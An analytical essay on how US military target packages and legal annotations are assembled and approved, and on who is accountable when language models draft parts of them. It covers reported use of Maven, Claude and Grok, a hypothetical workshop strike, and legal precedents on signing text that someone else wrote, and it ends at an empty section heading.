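# Who Is Responsible for Target Packages and Legal Justifications Drafted by Language Models?

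## What does the record of a military strike contain, and who signs it?

A target package, also called a target folder in US doctrine, is the file that military staff assemble on one proposed target before an attack. It contains the target's identity and location, the intelligence behind the proposal, forecasts of what a strike would achieve and how many civilians it might harm, and the approvals. It may also include a legal annotation, a written entry that states or reviews why the strike would be lawful. Analysts, planners and military lawyers write these parts, and the approving commander, an officer with authority to order the strike, accepts or rejects the result. The US Army uses the term "completed staff work" for bringing a superior a finished paper that needs only a yes or a no.

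Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now draft much of this text. It is hard to say whose judgment the file then records without knowing whose judgment it recorded when people wrote all of it. Even then, the judgment was not simply that of the person who signed the file.

The workshop file is an invented case. In it, staff ask a commander to approve a night strike on a vehicle workshop where, according to an intelligence report, mechanics repair rocket launchers. A clinic stands 90 metres away. The staff expect a strike to kill two civilians at night or nine during the day. Their newest imagery of the site is 14 months old.

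### The rules on attack

The law governing attacks comes mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. However, the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

The rule of distinction, in articles 48, 51 and 52, requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military objectives. The rule of proportionality, in article 51, forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where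 circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, counts a building as a military objective only if it passes two tests. The building must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A vehicle workshop is normally a civilian place, so the case for striking this one rests on its use, which can change. If enemy troops move out of a school they had occupied, for example, the school may stop being a lawful target. The legal test concerns what the workshop is now, but the imagery of it is 14 months old.

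According to Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*, the Pentagon in 2023 revised its legal manual, which had denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. To justify a strike, a file on the workshop therefore needs evidence of military use, not just a finding that nobody has seen civilians there.

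Article 82 obliges states to have legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders. In the US forces, these advisers are judge advocates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a judge advocate to be immediately available during targeting and recommend consulting one as early as possible at every level of command. The commander makes the decision and may go against the judge advocate's advice.

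### How a target reaches the commander

US doctrine arranges targeting in a cycle of six phases: objectives and guidance, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, execution, and combat assessment. Staff often run several at once. The cycle opens with guidance from the joint force commander, the officer in charge of a force drawn from several services, and that guidance settles, among other things, who may validate targets and who may approve the list of those to strike. For a planned strike the paper trail runs roughly like this:

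| Step | Main document | Who writes it | Who reviews or approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Entry on a list of possible targets; a new electronic folder | Intelligence staff or a component (the force's land, sea or air command, for example) | Target staff, against basic criteria |
| Target development | Folder on the target's function, location, importance and aimpoints | Target analysts, some of them in outside agencies | The command's quality control |
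| Vetting (optional) | Responses on the target's function and the risks of striking it | Intelligence agencies | The joint force's intelligence directorate coordinates |
| Validation | Entry on the joint or the restricted target list | Target staff | A validation board or similar body; the joint force commander has ultimate responsibility |
| Weapon choice | Weapon calculations and collateral damage estimate | Weapons specialists and trained estimate analysts | Component commander |
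| Legal review | Legal annotation | Judge advocate, or staff for a judge advocate to review | The commander weighs the advice |
| Approval | Prioritised target list, with short target briefs | Component planners and target staff | Joint force commander or a delegate |
| Post-strike assessment | Reports on damage, weapon performance and collateral damage | Assessment analysts | The command that the analysts support |

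The folder is a set of web pages and links to material in central databases, so it rarely has a single author. A regional command may build it, hand the work to a subordinate force, or ask another organisation to produce it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), the instruction on target development, the joint force must still ensure that the product meets its commander's requirements. The main intelligence database keeps a limited record of authorship, because only accounts with a "responsible producer" code can create, change or delete records in its controlled store, and the code identifies intelligence that approved experts have validated. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, the instruction also requires folders to cite their sources and contain at least some collateral damage considerations before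 vetting. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlights the instruction's warning, set in bold, that careless target development can in extreme cases do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

Vetting is optional. The joint force commander can ask for it where there is a high risk of mistaking what a target does, or where a site may have both civilian and military uses, so the workshop is a fair candidate. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that vetting is meant to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". If an agency puts its doubts about the workshop in writing, the commander can still go ahead and is no less responsible for the strike.

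At validation, a board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fight). A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted list if strikes on it are subject to conditions such as a ban on cluster munitions. The clinic belongs on a separate no-strike list of protected places. Because it is close to the target, the responsible commander must have an estimate of the harm a strike could do to it and take steps to limit that harm.

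This cycle has no separate phase for legal review. Validation includes checking compliance with the law, and judge advocates advise throughout. When component staff condense the file for the commander's decision, they are supposed to include target development data, weapon options, the collateral damage estimate, and the chance that the weapon will get through to the target. The legal annotation is not on that list, although the electronic folder has room for legal information.

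In a planned campaign, the commander approves what is mostly a list. Planners merge the nominations into a draft ranked by priority, and the commander approves it, rejects it or approves it with changes. By then, target staff have condensed the folders into target briefs, planners have used the briefs to build a recommended plan, and other staff have presented a summary of that plan. A commander who approves dozens of targets in one sitting may never open the workshop's folder. The workshop file, which covers one strike and names one commander, is closer to the practice for sensitive or urgent targets. But the human system already separated the evidence from the person who approves the strike before anyone added a language model.

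After the strike, analysts report on the physical damage, how the weapon performed and the collateral damage, and recommend whether to attack again. They work from the earlier papers, including the estimate of civilian harm, so they may judge the result against a mistake in the original folder.

### Estimating civilian harm

A collateral damage estimate uses a set method to forecast the harm to civilians and civilian objects from a given weapon on a given target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) combined the method and the no-strike rules in one instruction. The staff have revised it several times since. A course outline from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition and describes the five days of training that an estimate analyst needs, including 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 hours of practical exercises.

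In its publicly known form the method has five levels, and the analyst stops at the first one that yields a low risk. At level 1 the analyst checks that the target has a positive identification and looks for civilian or protected objects within a deliberately wide hazard area. Level 2 narrows that area to fit the size of the target and a broad class of weapon. Level 3 brings in the particular weapon. At level 4 the analyst looks for ways to reduce the harm by changing how the force delivers it, for example with a different aimpoint, fuze setting or direction of approach, and takes account of walls that would shield people nearby. Level 5 is for cases where some risk to civilians remains after all that, and it produces a number of casualties. In outline:

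expected casualties = affected floor area × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the share of the people in that area whom the weapon would probably kill or injure. The density figure is an estimate of how many people are usually there, based on the type of building and the time of day. It comes from tables produced by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's target development instruction. With the same bomb and aimpoint, the forecast for the workshop can fall from nine deaths by day to two by night because the density figure is lower at night.

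The estimate does not cover passers-by, weapons that malfunction or miss, or secondary explosions, which are a significant omission for a building that may contain rockets. It also depends on other people having identified the target correctly. Under the later edition of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the analyst who writes the estimate is not primarily responsible for confirming the target's identity. If the mechanics went back to repairing buses a year ago, the figure of two is wrong, and the analyst can do every step of the calculation correctly without finding out. Errors can also run in the same direction across many strikes. Defense Daily published a suggestion that the military recalibrate the method if it systematically understates civilian casualties.

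The result helps determine who may approve the strike. If the expected collateral damage exceeds the regional command's criteria for sensitive targets, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president. For years US forces also used a casualty cut-off value, the maximum number of possible noncombatant and civilian casualties per strike that a decision maker had the authority to approve (Adams, 2017). If the value had been five, the commander could have approved the workshop strike at night but would have had to send a daytime strike to a superior.

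The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, as Defense Daily reported in June 2021, though a commander could still write a similar limit into the orders for a given operation. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a value, or something like it, nothing forces a conversation about how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in their 2018 targeting manual that a decision to authorise a strike or refer it upward will not rest on casualty estimates alone. That is correct as a statement of the law, because proportionality compares deaths with military advantage and the two have no common unit. But Holewinski is also right, because a fixed number did ensure that someone more senior had to look, even though it could not establish whether a strike was lawful.

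### Strikes decided in minutes

Deliberate targeting is for targets that staff already know about and have planned to engage. Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear or become important during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. Some of these are designated time-sensitive targets. Only the joint force commander can make that designation, and doing so means accepting a higher risk in order to act faster.

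Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The fourth step includes most of the work that takes weeks in deliberate targeting. Staff validate the target, check it against the law and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and get a decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to dynamic and deliberate targeting, but accept that staff may know less about a fleeting target before they strike it. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may be able to complete nearly all the steps by itself, with a much shorter approval process.

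When a target is time-sensitive, staff enter it in shared software and coordinate over hotlines and radio, so the record is largely chat logs, voice recordings and ticked boxes. The student guide of the US Joint Targeting School, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, includes a decision matrix for such targets, a form suited to quick decisions. If a drone crew had just watched a launcher roll into the workshop, the legal annotation might consist of a tick and the word "concur". Much of the commander's thinking about acceptable risk would be in guidance written days or weeks earlier, without this workshop or this clinic in mind.

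### Allied practice

Britain, most other NATO members and Australia, which is outside the alliance, have joined Additional Protocol I, so articles 57 and 82 bind them as treaty law. Their difference with the United States shows in the footnotes to NATO doctrine. The 2016 edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, since replaced, included a rule that when several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker should choose the one with the least risk of collateral damage. The United States entered a reservation against the wording of this rule, which is much the same as one in article 57. In the 2021 edition, which the British government publishes, the United States objects to the definition of a target. The NATO definition includes areas, groups of people and even mindsets, while the US definition covers an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary.

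In a coalition, each country usually also has an officer, called the "red card holder", who can refuse to let that country take part in a strike. The record of one attack may therefore contain several national approvals, each based on a slightly different reading of the law.

### The workshop file as people would write it

Cut down to the sentences that matter, a competent staff would give the commander something like the following.

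| Sentence in the file | What kind of statement it is | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| The site is a vehicle workshop. A clinic on the no-strike list stands 90 metres away. | Fact | Target analyst |
| According to one source, mechanics there repair rocket launchers. | Fact, but only that the source said so | Intelligence analyst |
| The newest imagery is 14 months old and shows no civilian use on that date. | Fact | Imagery analyst |
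| The workshop is probably still repairing launchers. | Estimate | Intelligence analyst |
| Destroying it would interrupt launcher repairs for several weeks. | Estimate | Target analyst |
| Expected civilian deaths are two by night and nine by day. | Estimate | Collateral damage analyst |
| By its use the workshop contributes effectively to military action, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. | Judgment | Judge advocate, in the legal annotation |
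| Two expected deaths are not excessive in relation to that advantage. | Judgment | Judge advocate as advice; the commander has to make it |
| Strike by night, and get new imagery first if an aircraft is free. | Judgment about precautions | Operations staff |
| Approved, or not approved. | Decision | Approving commander |

An investigator could check the facts against a map, a source report and a dated image, and could check the estimates if given the method and the inputs. The judgments can't be looked up. They depend on the reasoning of the person who made them and on the statements that come before them in the record. The legal annotation, for example, holds only if the workshop is still repairing launchers, and the only evidence for that is one source and an old image.

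The language model's draft of the same file describes the imagery differently: "recent imagery confirms no civilian use". This still reads as a report of fact, but it omits the date and turns a lack of civilian activity on one day 14 months ago into a confirmation about the present. The rest of the file can stay the same, except for the request for new imagery, which no longer seems necessary.

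## Which parts of the record do language models now draft?

Senior officials have confirmed to Congress and in court that the US military uses language models in targeting, but they have disclosed much less about what the models write. There is reasonable evidence that models summarise intelligence and help propose courses of action, but hardly any that they write the legal parts of a strike file.

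### Maven and the models inside it

Most of the evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a user can pick a target that the software has detected, compare the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike in the same program.

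Use of Maven grew quickly during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September. Another official told the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day.

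Much of this work does not need a language model. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) points out that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than language models. It describes Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven used at the time, as a sophisticated interface that does not directly recommend targets.

Models do more in other accounts. CSIS lists three Palantir tools: one works on documents that users upload, one provides interactive assistants, and one lets staff build functions that run on a language model. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Maven with Claude to generate target lists and rank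 them by strategic importance. This fits Defense One's account only if Claude passes the request to other software that does the ranking.

Tools like these could draft a target summary or a course-of-action paper. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told the Washington Post that AI lets the military develop targeting packages "at machine speed rather than human speed". But Scharre was speaking as an outside analyst, and a package contains much more than prose. None of these accounts includes a real strike file or identifies a paragraph in one that a model wrote.

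The military's own statements are vaguer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in a video briefing on 11 March that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through large amounts of data in seconds. In this statement, which Klare quotes, Cooper describes searching and sorting but doesn't mention drafting.

### The Grok declaration

The most specific official evidence is a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on the military value of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The US government submitted it in June 2026 when it asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit against xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued the company over air pollution from the gas turbines that power its data centres.

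According to the Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), Grok, working through Maven, enabled US forces to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. However, the government's lawyers supplied the subject of that sentence, and their quotation from Stanley's declaration begins at "enabled". eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes the same words with Maven as the subject. Stanley does credit Grok with "greatly increased operational efficiency" but, as Air Force Times noted, did not explain how operators had used it. The declaration was also meant to persuade a judge that a power cut at xAI would harm national security, so Stanley had a reason to make Grok's contribution sound large.

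The dates are also a problem. Air Force Times takes the 96 hours to be the first four days of the war. But *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reported in April that Claude supplied Maven's natural-language functions, and named xAI as one of the companies in line to replace Anthropic. The Pentagon was dropping Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Stanley's 96 hours may have come later in the campaign, or both models may have been running at once. By September the change was complete, at least in Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Michael added that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster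 than both.

*Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026), in The Hill, quotes Stanley's sworn statement that Grok has functions tailored to "military planning workflows" and "report synthesis and generation". This is good evidence that the Pentagon has a model that writes reports, but it doesn't establish that target packages are among them, since the same list includes medical supply lines and personnel management.

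Stanley also said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (word fragments) a day on the top-secret network, and equated this to as many as six million pages. A count of tokens processed normally includes what a model reads as well as what it writes. For example, an analyst who uploads a 200-page file and asks a one-line question about it adds 200 pages to the total, even if the model drafts only one sentence for the record.

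### Where the claim about legal justifications comes from

Many accounts of the war repeat the bolder claim that Claude supplied legal justifications for strikes on Iran. The earliest traceable source is the Guardian. In the first days of the war, The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cited the newspaper as reporting that Palantir's system "uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike". The Decoder names no official or document as the source.

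Even if the sentence is accurate, it supports a weaker claim than the popular version. It describes Palantir's system, which includes much software besides Claude. Evaluating legal grounds also differs from writing a justification. A program that compares a target's coordinates with the no-strike list could fit the description without producing any legal text.

Other parts of the story also shift from "the system" to "Claude". The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, first attributed the suggestion of hundreds of targets, with coordinates, to Maven as a whole. AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Claude AI Used to Identify 1,000 Iran Targets* then listed it among Claude's own tasks.

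Other early reporting does not support the legal claim. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of what Claude did in the campaign: intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. In the planning process Defense One describes, a lawyer informs the commander about the consequences of different strikes.

The closest official statement came in May, when Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that AI agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for language models, were giving "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". Stanley presents these agents as a replacement for static manuals, so users presumably ask them questions about the rules and get answers. Vincent describes GenAI.mil as an unclassified tool, so it is unlikely to hold target folders. According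 to CSIS, Maven has a policy library that runs on a language model, but staff use it to handle requests to share intelligence with allies.

None of the official documents cited here confirms that a language model has drafted a legal annotation for a strike. The claim about Iran rests on one newspaper sentence that later writers made stronger. It could still be true, because strike files are secret and staff can adopt a tool without announcing it. One official told Vincent that team members may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. A judge advocate with forty annotations to write might also run them through AI, but this is a guess based on incentives.

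None of these officials or reporters describes a language model writing a civilian-harm narrative, the passage that explains a casualty estimate or describes the harm after a strike.

### How a drafting tool works

Public descriptions of Maven's tools do not explain how they work internally, but software that drafts documents from a database commonly follows four steps.

1. **Retrieval.** An analyst asks for a draft on a particular target. The software searches the databases for entries about it and copies the best matches into the model's input. If the search misses a document with an important caveat, the model drafts without it.
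2. **Template.** Ordinary code copies fixed items, such as coordinates, into a standard form. These usually come through intact. The form also has boxes for free text.
3. **Linking prose.** The model fills those boxes. It generates text one token at a time, and each token is a likely continuation of the instructions, the retrieved entries and the draft so far. Unless the developers have added a separate check, nothing compares the finished sentence with the entry behind it.
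4. **Editing and approval.** A member of staff corrects the draft and sends it up for approval. The page already looks finished, so anyone who wants to know what the model left out has to go back to the original entries.

Suppose the imagery analyst's entry on the workshop has a date from 14 months ago in one field and the remark "newest imagery shows no civilian use" in another. The remark is correct, since this is the newest image on file, but the search returns it without the date. The model then drafts "recent imagery confirms no civilian use". It changes "newest" to "recent" because the form has a box for current civilian activity, so it has to write about the present, and "shows" to "confirms" because target packages tend to sound firm.

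A human editor might make either change for style. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) warns that generative AI sometimes fabricates information or citations, but the model has invented nothing here. The image exists, and a reviewer who opens it will see no civilians. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to check the image's date and ask whether one old picture can confirm anything about tonight. Old intelligence is also dangerous in files that people write. It reportedly preceded the strike on a school in Minab, which no official has publicly attributed to an AI error.

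The estimates in the file can harden in the same way:

| What the staff wrote | What the model might draft | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The workshop is probably still repairing launchers. | The workshop, which repairs rocket launchers, stands 90 metres from a clinic. | An estimate has become background to a different fact. |
| Expected civilian deaths are two by night. | A night strike will kill no more than two civilians. | A forecast has become an upper limit. |
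| By its use the workshop contributes effectively to military action. | As an active repair site, the workshop contributes effectively to military action. | The legal judgment now includes a claim of fact that nobody has established. |
| Strike by night, and get new imagery first if an aircraft is free. | Strike by night. | The precaution has gone. |

The sentence about the clinic is probably the hardest to catch. In the original sentence, "probably" qualified the main claim, and reducing that claim to a passing description leaves no natural place for the word. A reviewer will check the 90 metres, find the distance correct, and move on.

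The model leaves out the request for new imagery because it generates the recommendation after the sentence about imagery and takes that sentence as part of its input. That sentence already reports recent confirmation, so the draft gives no reason to send an aircraft for another look. This example illustrates how such errors can arise and is not evidence of how often Maven's users encounter them.

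### Summaries, judgments and recommendations

A model that summarises shortens an existing text. For example, the statement that mechanics at the workshop repair rocket launchers comes from a source report. The summary may be wrong, as the imagery sentence is, but a reviewer can check it against that report.

When a model drafts a judgment, there may be no earlier human reasoning to check it against. Suppose the draft says that "two expected deaths are not excessive in relation to that advantage". If a judge advocate had already reached that view and asked the model to put it into a paragraph, the judge advocate can check the paragraph against the reasoning behind it. If nobody has yet weighed the deaths against the military advantage, the judge advocate starts with the model's answer and edits it.

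A recommendation is a choice of one option over others, such as a night strike over a day strike, and it need not contain any prose. The ranked target lists that Klare describes are recommendations about what to hit first, even if people write every word in the target folders.

Public evidence suggests that language models are used to summarise and, less clearly, to recommend. It does not show them drafting legal judgments about strikes. In practice, though, whether a model is summarising or drafting can depend on what is already in the file. If staff ask a model to summarise the legal basis for striking the workshop and a judge advocate has written an annotation, it will summarise the annotation. If there is no annotation, it may well write a legal basis itself, in a paragraph that looks much the same.

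## What does a signature mean on a document someone else wrote?

Suppose a model writes the legal basis for striking the workshop, a staff officer sends the file up, and the commander approves it. The commander's name is now on a paragraph that no one on the staff wrote. Armies have long had customs for putting one person's name to another's words, and those customs are the natural place to start in working out what the approval means.

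### Completed staff work

The best-known statement of the practice comes from the headquarters of the US Army's military police. In *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, Lerch (1942) told staff officers how to prepare a paper for their chief to sign. They could consult one another about the details, but not the chief. They were to "study, write, restudy and rewrite" until they had a single proposal, the best of those they had considered. Normally they would hand it over as one document without a covering explanation, so that the chief could adopt their views "by simply signing his name".

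Lerch could ask so little of the chief because the memorandum holds the drafter to a demanding standard. It ends with a test: if you were the chief, would you sign this paper and stake your professional reputation on its being right? A drafter whose answer is no has to take the paper back and work on it again. A quick signature from the chief is reasonable only if somebody has already answered yes.

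The method has a drawback even when everyone does the job well. The chief sees one proposal and none of the rejected ones, and may learn of the drafter's doubts only by asking. Lerch was also writing for an administrative office, whereas targeting staff are supposed to give a commander weapon options and a casualty estimate along with the recommendation. The doctrine therefore describes how targeting staff habitually work better than it describes the documents they produce.

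Current US Army rules allow someone other than the decision-maker to sign a document. The regulation on correspondence lets an officer with delegated authority sign beneath the line "FOR THE COMMANDER", which shows that the officer is acting on the commander's authority. Someone who signs for an absent colleague writes "for" beside the colleague's typed name. Under the Army's command policy, commanders who delegate authority keep overall responsibility for what their command does. A captain can therefore draft a letter that a major signs on a general's authority. Signing beneath the general's authority line does not give the major the power to approve a strike, which comes from the orders for the operation.

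### Four things a person can do by signing

The commander who signs the workshop file might be authorising an act, vouching for facts, adopting reasons or accepting responsibility. People arguing about machine drafting often conflate these.

| What the signer does | In the workshop file | Does it work if the commander has not read the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorises an act | The aircrew may attack the workshop tonight. | Yes, if the commander has the authority and means to approve this strike. |
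| Vouches for facts | The imagery is recent. | No. The commander's only ground for saying so is trust in whoever prepared the file. |
| Adopts reasons | Two deaths are not excessive, given what the strike would achieve. | Only on paper, because the commander has not weighed anything. |
| Accepts responsibility | The commander answers for the strike and its consequences. | Yes. |

A reader can't tell from the word "approved" above a name which of these the commander has done. Some institutions define what a signature certifies. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) explained in a letter to the Senate that lawyers who sign a federal court filing certify that it has no improper purpose and that the law gives it at least some support. They must make a reasonable inquiry before signing. The published US targeting manuals set out who approves a strike but do not appear to list what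 the approval certifies.

The Army has begun to attach statements of this sort to machine-assisted writing. *Reinforcing the Foundation* (Meek, 2026), a paper on teaching sergeants how staffs work, includes a disclaimer that GPT-based services helped to produce it. The disclaimer assigns responsibility for the contents to the author and states that the content "has been reviewed for accuracy", but it doesn't name a reviewer. The omission hardly matters in a training paper. If the workshop file had the same disclaimer, an investigator would know who was responsible but not whether anyone had opened the image.

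### The case that machine drafting changes nothing

Commanders have long signed documents that others wrote. A general may read only the summary of a forty-page plan before approving it, but it is still considered the general's plan, not that of the major who typed it. One view is that the law governs the decision to attack, so the commander's duties under article 57 are the same whether a captain or a model writes the file.

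This is also a good rule. If authorship mattered, the commander could say after a bad strike that the false sentence came from the software. Holding the signer to the text removes that excuse and gives the signer a reason to read it. Staff officers were not so reliable either. They copy last week's paragraphs, write when they are tired, and shade their estimates towards what the commander wants to hear. A captain could easily have written "recent imagery" too, and the commander would still have had only the paper and the chance to ask about it.

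This argument seems right about authorisation and responsibility. The strike on the workshop is the commander's act whoever wrote the file, and a rule that excused the commander because a machine had drafted it would be a bad one. (Whether the commander has also committed a crime depends on what the commander knew.)

But a commander can be fully answerable for a judgment that nobody made. If the model drafts the sentence saying that two deaths would not be excessive, the judge advocate skims it, and the commander signs, the commander is clearly responsible, but no person has compared the deaths with the value of stopping the repairs. This could also happen with human drafts, but it was less likely, because a commander who signed without much thought was usually adopting a view that some officer held.

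### The case that it changes something

The opposing argument is about that officer, who has beliefs about the target, owes duties, and can object, answer questions and be punished. The officer also had to think about the workshop to write about it. Some of these differences matter more than others.

An analyst who writes that the workshop is "probably" still repairing launchers is reporting a degree of confidence. When a model writes "probably", the word may not reflect the strength of the evidence in the file, which is a problem whether or not models have beliefs. With a human author, somebody likely believed the sentence, but this was never certain, because an officer who pastes in a standard paragraph may hold no particular belief about it.

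Duties and punishment are easier to preserve, because they can attach to the person who submits the draft. Trial judges in Georgia often let a lawyer for one side draft the orders they sign. According to FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, a prosecutor in a murder case used AI to draft the order that denied Payne a new trial, and nine of its citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. At oral argument, the Georgia Supreme Court asked whether those citations had been in the version the prosecutor submitted. The prosecutor did not believe so. The court then demanded a written explanation, and the prosecutor admitted in an affidavit to using AI without checking the citations. In May 2026 the court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months.

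The judges in that case could still hold someone accountable for machine-drafted text because they had a person to question and punish, though they had to ask twice. An investigator can also question a model, but its fluent answer will be new text rather than a memory of how it wrote the original, and the model will face no consequences if that answer is wrong.

Human analysts and models differ less in their ability to object than it first appears. An imagery analyst who knows that the picture is 14 months old can refuse to release the entry or complain to a higher command. A model can flag an old image or decline to draft if its developers have set it up to do so, and it might do this more often than a junior officer with a career to protect. But the staff can delete the model's warning or run the request again, whereas an analyst who disagrees will still be there the next day and may testify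 later.

The hardest point to answer is that writing a document makes the writer think about what it says. To write the sentence about imagery, an analyst has to open the entry and find the date, and it is hard to type "14 months old" without wondering whether that is good enough. A judge advocate who has to explain in writing why two deaths are not excessive has to come up with a reason. Making an officer answerable for a model's draft gives the officer a reason to do this thinking in some other way, but does not itself restore it.

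Staff can also deliberate without writing the draft themselves. They can talk a target through in a meeting, or a judge advocate can reach a view before opening the draft. An officer who saves an hour of typing could use it to read the source reports. Plenty of military writing also involves very little thought. But drafting the paperwork used to involve deliberation at least some of the time, and an army that uses a drafting tool has to provide for that deliberation separately. Experiments on reviewers are needed to determine whether reviewing a finished draft is an adequate substitute. Officers also may not have the saved hour available for reading source reports. Meek describes an expectation in the Army that new systems will take over analytical roles and reduce the need for people, and warns that those who remain will need much more expertise.

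### Forwarding a draft unread

An officer who sends a model's draft to the commander without reading it has not done staff work by Lerch's standard. The officer has not studied the problem or compared alternatives, and can't honestly say whether the paper deserves a signature.

The officer might reply that staff rely on tools all the time. The analyst who forecasts two deaths from a night strike takes the population density from a table and does not count the neighbours. The officer could argue that if the drafting tool had been right in 990 of the last 1,000 files, it would be just as reasonable to forward the next one without checking it.

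For coordinates and other fixed items, this is a fair point. But a density table does one defined job, and the analyst knows which figures went into the calculation. A good record over 1,000 files is evidence that the tool's drafts are usually accurate, but the officer can't tell from it whether this draft is accurate about this workshop, which is what Lerch wanted the drafter to stake a reputation on. And no one could have scored the tool on the proportionality sentence, because there is no agreed set of right answers.

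The practice is dangerous because the paper still looks like completed staff work. Commanders who are used to good staffs treat a clean, finished document as a sign that someone has worked through the problem. Lerch assured staff officers that the chief would usually recognise a proper result at once. Without a covering note, the commander may be unable to tell a file that an officer spent two days on from one that the officer forwarded in four seconds.

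One remedy is to make people state aloud the basis for an AI system's recommendation. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical case in which a commander has ninety seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI system has recommended, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article proposes that the operator state the recommendation, the system's confidence score, the model and any warning about its data, and that the commander acknowledge each item before authorising the strike. Above a set level of risk, a second officer would also have to agree.

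Much of this could become a ritual, since a commander can repeat a confidence score of 0.94 without knowing what it measures. The article's script for the legal officer is more promising because it begins with the question of whether the target is lawful on the evidence the force holds independently of the AI. To answer that for the workshop, someone would have to find the picture.

### Judges who sign a party's findings

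American judges have argued for decades about whether a judge can adopt findings that a lawyer wrote. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). Phyllis Anderson was the only woman among eight applicants for the job of city recreation director, which the city offered to a man. The trial judge found sex discrimination, using findings that Anderson's lawyer had drafted. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision. It thought the way the judge had prepared the opinion justified "close scrutiny of the record", as quoted in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015).

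The Supreme Court sided with Anderson. The justices criticised the practice and warned that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate when they write the findings. Even so, they held that findings a judge adopts word for word are still the court's own, and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous.

This is probably the best legal support for the view that machine drafting changes nothing, but the facts of the case were less extreme than the rule allows. The trial judge first wrote a memorandum setting out the essential findings, and he let the city respond to the lawyer's draft. The final version differed considerably from that draft. So the judge had done much of the thinking, and an opponent had checked the draft for mistakes.

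Later courts have disagreed about how much deference a copied text deserves. The Ninth Circuit (1996) named three other appeals courts that take a judge's lack of personal attention into account, and described its own approach as even more critical. But in *Black v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1997), the same court cited *Anderson* for the proposition that verbatim adoption is not grounds for reversal.

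Under *Anderson*, the adopted reasons are officially the judge's, whether or not the judge thought them through. That fiction is tolerable in court because the trial judge has heard the witnesses, the losing side can challenge the findings, and an appeals court can overturn them. A commander has usually seen only the file. Nobody at the targeting meeting represents the patients in the clinic unless a member of staff decides to, and there is no appeal before the aircraft takes off. If the commander has not really adopted the reasons, nobody later in the process is likely to notice.

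### The orders that judges withdrew

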